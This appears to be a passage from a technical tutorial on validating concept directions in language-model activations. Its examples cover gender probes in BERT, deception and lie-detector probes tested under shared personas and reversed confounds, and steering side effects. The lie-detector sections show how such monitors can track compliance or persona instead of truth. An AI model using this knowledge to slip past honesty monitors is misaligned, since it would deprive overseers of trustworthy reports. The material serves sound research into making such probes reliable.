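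| Gender direction | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Difference of means | 99.1 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Best case | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |

All three directions predict gender almost perfectly. But after the logistic regression direction is removed, a new classifier still recovers gender with 98.7% accuracy, while removing the difference of means direction lowers the accuracy to 58.6%. BERT's activations therefore contain gender information in several subspaces, and different subspaces can carry the same concept equally well. If a direction predicts a concept accurately, it contains information about that concept, but it may not be the only direction that does or the one the model uses.

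The perfect purity scores are weak evidence against confounds. Always guessing the most common of the 28 professions gives an error rate of 70%, and a classifier that sees only a single number can hardly improve on that, even if the number separates nurses from engineers. A better test for a particular confound uses two professions at a time, within each gender.

Purity can be informative when the activations represent the other concept strongly. Naowarat and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT models fine-tuned to classify professions. The difference of means for gender then had a purity of only 54.1%, and its retention fell to 72.9%. LEACE had a purity of 70.1% and a retention of 95.9%. This fits the calculation for the biographies, in which the difference of means contains more of a confound when the activations represent that confound more strongly.

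Low purity can reflect a real association between two concepts rather than a faulty estimate. The profession subspace found by LEACE had a purity of 26.6%, compared with a best case of 46.5%, so it contained information about gender. But even the true professions would predict gender to some extent in these biographies. Naowarat and colleagues note that good scores are impossible when two concepts are fundamentally entangled.

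### Reversing the correlation

A direction that relies on a confound should fail when the confound indicates the wrong answer. For the biographies, a researcher can test whether a direction ranks female engineers above male nurses. The table compares AUROCs for this test and for the easy task of ranking female nurses above male engineers.

| Direction | Female nurses and male engineers | Female engineers and male nurses |
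|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| *a* + 0.42*b* (discriminant) | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| *a* + 0.8*b* (difference of means) | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| *a* − 0.8*b* (edited copies only) | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The last row shows why both columns are necessary. The direction in that row has as much leakage as the difference of means, but with the opposite sign, and it gets the best score on the reversed set. A researcher who tested only on reversed examples would prefer it to the clean direction.

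An AUROC below 0.5 means the confound influences the ranking more than the target does. If occupation moved the activation twice as far as gender, the difference of means would score only 0.005 on the reversed set. Devbunova used rewritten user prompts to run this kind of test for evaluation awareness.

### Lie detectors under a shared persona

In September 2026, von Klinski and colleagues published the most thorough use of this test so far. They examined eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception in Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 1,486 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt (the instruction at the start of a chat) telling it to be a helpful assistant, and once with a system prompt giving it one of 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. It answered truthfully as the assistant and falsely as the persona.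 They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's answer as the assistant, even if it fits the persona.

In these data, the system prompt alone reveals whether an answer is true. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore added a shared-persona condition, in which both answers follow the persona prompt, so a probe can no longer use the prompt to tell them apart. But the true answer is now also the less likely one, and it goes against the instruction to play the persona.

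They built three further test sets, each of which reverses the usual relationship between truth and one possible confound:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees a quiz that awards points for false answers, with many false answers already given. In all 100 test pairs, it then assigned a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt might describe Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. It states that the reply may agree or disagree with her, so the true answer contradicts her belief without breaking an instruction.
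- **Compliance.** The system prompt might require a number in square brackets. Asked for 7 + 6, the true answer "(13)" breaks this rule and the false answer "[11]" follows it.

The table gives the AUROCs for Llama. It omits one earlier version of the statement probe and two probes built from the answers to a single question, which performed poorly even with separate prompts.

| Training data of the probe | Separate prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
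|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements with and without "not" | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
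| Paired answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Repaired probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All these probes appear to work with separate prompts. In the shared-persona condition, two of the earlier probes fall below chance. On the compliance test, every earlier probe in the table falls below chance, so their scores depend more on whether an answer follows the format than on whether it is true.

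When von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991, compared with 0.328 under the shared persona. The false answers were equally out of place after the assistant prompt, so the drop under the shared persona is not simply caused by answers the model would not have written.

### The repaired probe

Von Klinski and colleagues built their repaired probe by adding examples in which the true answer disobeys the system prompt. In one, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both answers, with "Yes" labeled honest and "No" labeled deceptive. The false answer follows the instruction and has a probability above 99%, so these examples reverse how honesty relates to both compliance and likelihood. They make up a third of the training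 data, and the rest are statements with and without "not".

The new examples account for only part of the improvement. The table shows the effect of adding changes cumulatively, one at a time, to a probe trained on plain statements.

| Change | Shared persona | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, read at their last token | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Read at the token that ends the turn | 0.898 | 0.164 |
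| Put the statements in a chat | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Add questions with a false instructed answer | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Changing the token produced most of the gain under the shared persona, while the new examples solved the compliance problem. The last row uses only two of the three topics in the final training set. Adding the third, chemical elements, made almost no difference.

The perfect compliance score is unsurprising, because the training data contained the same conflict. A probe could also get this score by overcorrecting, like *a* − 0.8*b* in the biographies, and treating disobedience as a sign of truth. But such a probe should do worse when truth and obedience agree. The repaired probe scored 0.978 when both answers followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so there is no sign of overcorrection.

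The repaired probe also kept an average AUROC of at least 0.900 on both Gemma models, with separate prompts and with a shared persona. It did worse on fictional characters, scoring 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter world on Gemma 3 under the shared persona. All the conversations had a single turn, so the results do not show how the probe performs when a model drifts into a persona during a long conversation.

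### Confounds that change with the answer

The probe trained on paired answers had the largest training set, with 129,776 responses. Each true answer was paired with a false answer to the same question under the same system prompt, so every property of the prompt cancels, as in a minimal pair. Yet on Llama the probe scored only 0.032 on the compliance test.

Whether an answer follows an instruction depends on the answer as well as the prompt. If the true answers in the training pairs also tend to be the compliant ones, then compliance is a side effect of the edit, and subtraction leaves it in the direction. To separate truth from compliance, the training data would need pairs in which the false answer is the compliant one.

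The failure differed between models. The same training data gave a compliance score of 0.989 on Gemma 3 and 0.355 on Gemma 4. On Llama, the probe also did well under the shared persona, where the true answer disobeys the persona instruction. Obeying a formatting rule and staying in character may therefore be different properties for the model, although both count as compliance.

On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 for likelihood, 1.000 for persona belief and 0.990 for compliance. It also scored 1.000 on the persona answers with separate prompts, but only 0.171 under the shared persona. Perhaps the model answers the follow-up question in character, so that when playing a flat-earther it denies having lied about the shape of the Earth. Passing tests for three known confounds did not rule out another.

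### Steering while measuring other changes

Adding the direction to the model's activations tests whether it changes only the target concept. The usual scores rate fluency, instruction following and the presence of the concept. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), these measure a trade-off with capability but do not explicitly test other concepts. A gender direction could therefore score well on all three while also changing a character's occupation from engineer to nurse.

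In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) define ideal steering using word pairs. Suppose that after "He is my" a model assigns a probability of 0.54 to "father", 0.06 to "mother" and 0.40 to "friend". Ideal steering towards female moves probability from "father" to "mother" and leaves "friend" at 0.40.

Even a clean direction can fail this test. Suppose the probabilities of "mother", "father" and "friend" start at 0.06, 0.54 and 0.40, and the direction raises the score of "mother", lowers that of "father" by the same amount and does not affect "friend". At a strength that triples the weight of "mother" and divides that of "father" by three, the weights are 0.18, 0.18 and 0.40. These add up to only 0.76, so rescaling them to add up to one raises the probability of "friend" to 0.53. At twice that strength, "mother" has 0.54, "father" has 0.06 and "friend" is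 back at 0.40.

Their three measures detect this drift. The total probability of the gendered pair falls from 0.60 to 0.47. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities of "parent" and "friend", which measures how much the two distributions differ, is 0.03. The third measure, the sum of the changes in inverse rank weighted by the original probabilities, is 0.5 because "parent" falls from first place to second and "friend" rises to first.

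In experiments on Gemma-3-4B, adding a direction often moved probability to unrelated words at intermediate strengths. An alternative method, which moves the model's average output vector along the direction, preserved the other probabilities better on all three measures. A steering test can therefore fail because of how the researcher applied the direction, which is a reason to test several strengths. These experiments steered the model's final layer, while most steering is applied to earlier layers.

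### Side effects and their controls

For longer texts, researchers have to score the other behaviours directly. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) estimated directions by difference of means and measured how each one affected 67 behaviours in three models. They used several steering strengths and six kinds of prompt, and a separate language model scored every answer from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

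Steering with random directions and steering with the sign reversed are both essential controls. Random directions show how much any disturbance of the same size would change the scores. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that weak steering sometimes improved results on unrelated measures, and that steering the opposite way removed or reversed the improvement. This suggests the effect came from the direction itself.

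Some side effects of this kind are not leakage. Ong and colleagues found that steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18% to 26% of the pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs. Overlap between two directions is symmetric, so it cannot explain such results on its own. The cosine between directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of five other similarity measures explained only 23%. A low cosine with the refusal direction did not show that steering would leave refusals unchanged.

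Later layers can also add associations that were not in the direction. If a model has learned that nurses are usually women, steering with a perfectly clean gender direction may still make it mention hospitals more often. Changing "he" to "she" in the prompt, without steering, provides a useful baseline. If steering changes occupation much more than this edit does when both change gender by the same amount, leakage is a likely cause.

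The choice of problems used to measure side effects also matters. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos tested a vector meant to help Llama-3.2-1B recognise contradictions. When they applied it only to the kinds of problem the model had failed, accuracy rose to 100%. When they applied it to problems whose correct answer was "entailment", accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, with 298 false answers of "contradiction". A test on unrelated trivia questions would not have revealed this, because their answers use neither label.

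Reversing the correlation is a useful test for steering vectors too. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a vector built to favour correct answers in Gemma-3-4B. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already gave a higher probability, even when that answer was wrong. A researcher who tested it only on questions the model usually got right would have concluded that it represented correctness.

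### A stable direction for the wrong concept

Some faults are in the examples themselves, and no test built from the same examples can find them. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) reports a study in which 31 people checked text pairs for 17 concepts. None of the ten pairs for moral valence (whether a text makes any moral judgement) was clean, because they contrasted good with bad instead of moral with neutral. The pairs still produced a stable direction that affected the model's output, and a probe perfectly separated the two sides of the pairs, but the direction represented moral polarity.

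Wording can have a similar effect. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that two directions for evaluation awareness agreed far less when they came from different wordings of the concept than when they came from separate halves of the examples with one wording. The wording even determined whether evaluation awareness seemed to rise or fall with model size. Sood's checks on pairs include a comparison across templates for this reason.

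### Checklist

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out examples | The direction predicts the label in similar data | Whether it does so through the target or a confound |
| Predicting the confound within each target class | The score depends on a confound the researcher has labeled | Whether this is due to leakage or to overlap between the true directions |
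| Retention and target accuracy outside the subspace | How much target information lies inside and outside it | Which of several informative directions the model uses |
| Purity and interference | Whether another concept is readable inside the subspace, and whether removing the subspace damages it | Small leakage from a concept with many classes |
| Original and reversed correlations | Whether a known confound changes the ranking, and in which direction | Whether an untested confound does the same |
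| Steering, with random and reversed directions as controls | Adding the direction changes other behaviours | Whether the cause is leakage, the strength or the model's own associations |
| Estimating again from new wordings and sources | The direction depends on how the researcher wrote or chose the examples | An error common to all the versions |
| Having people read the examples | The examples vary something other than the intended concept | Associations that exist only inside the model |
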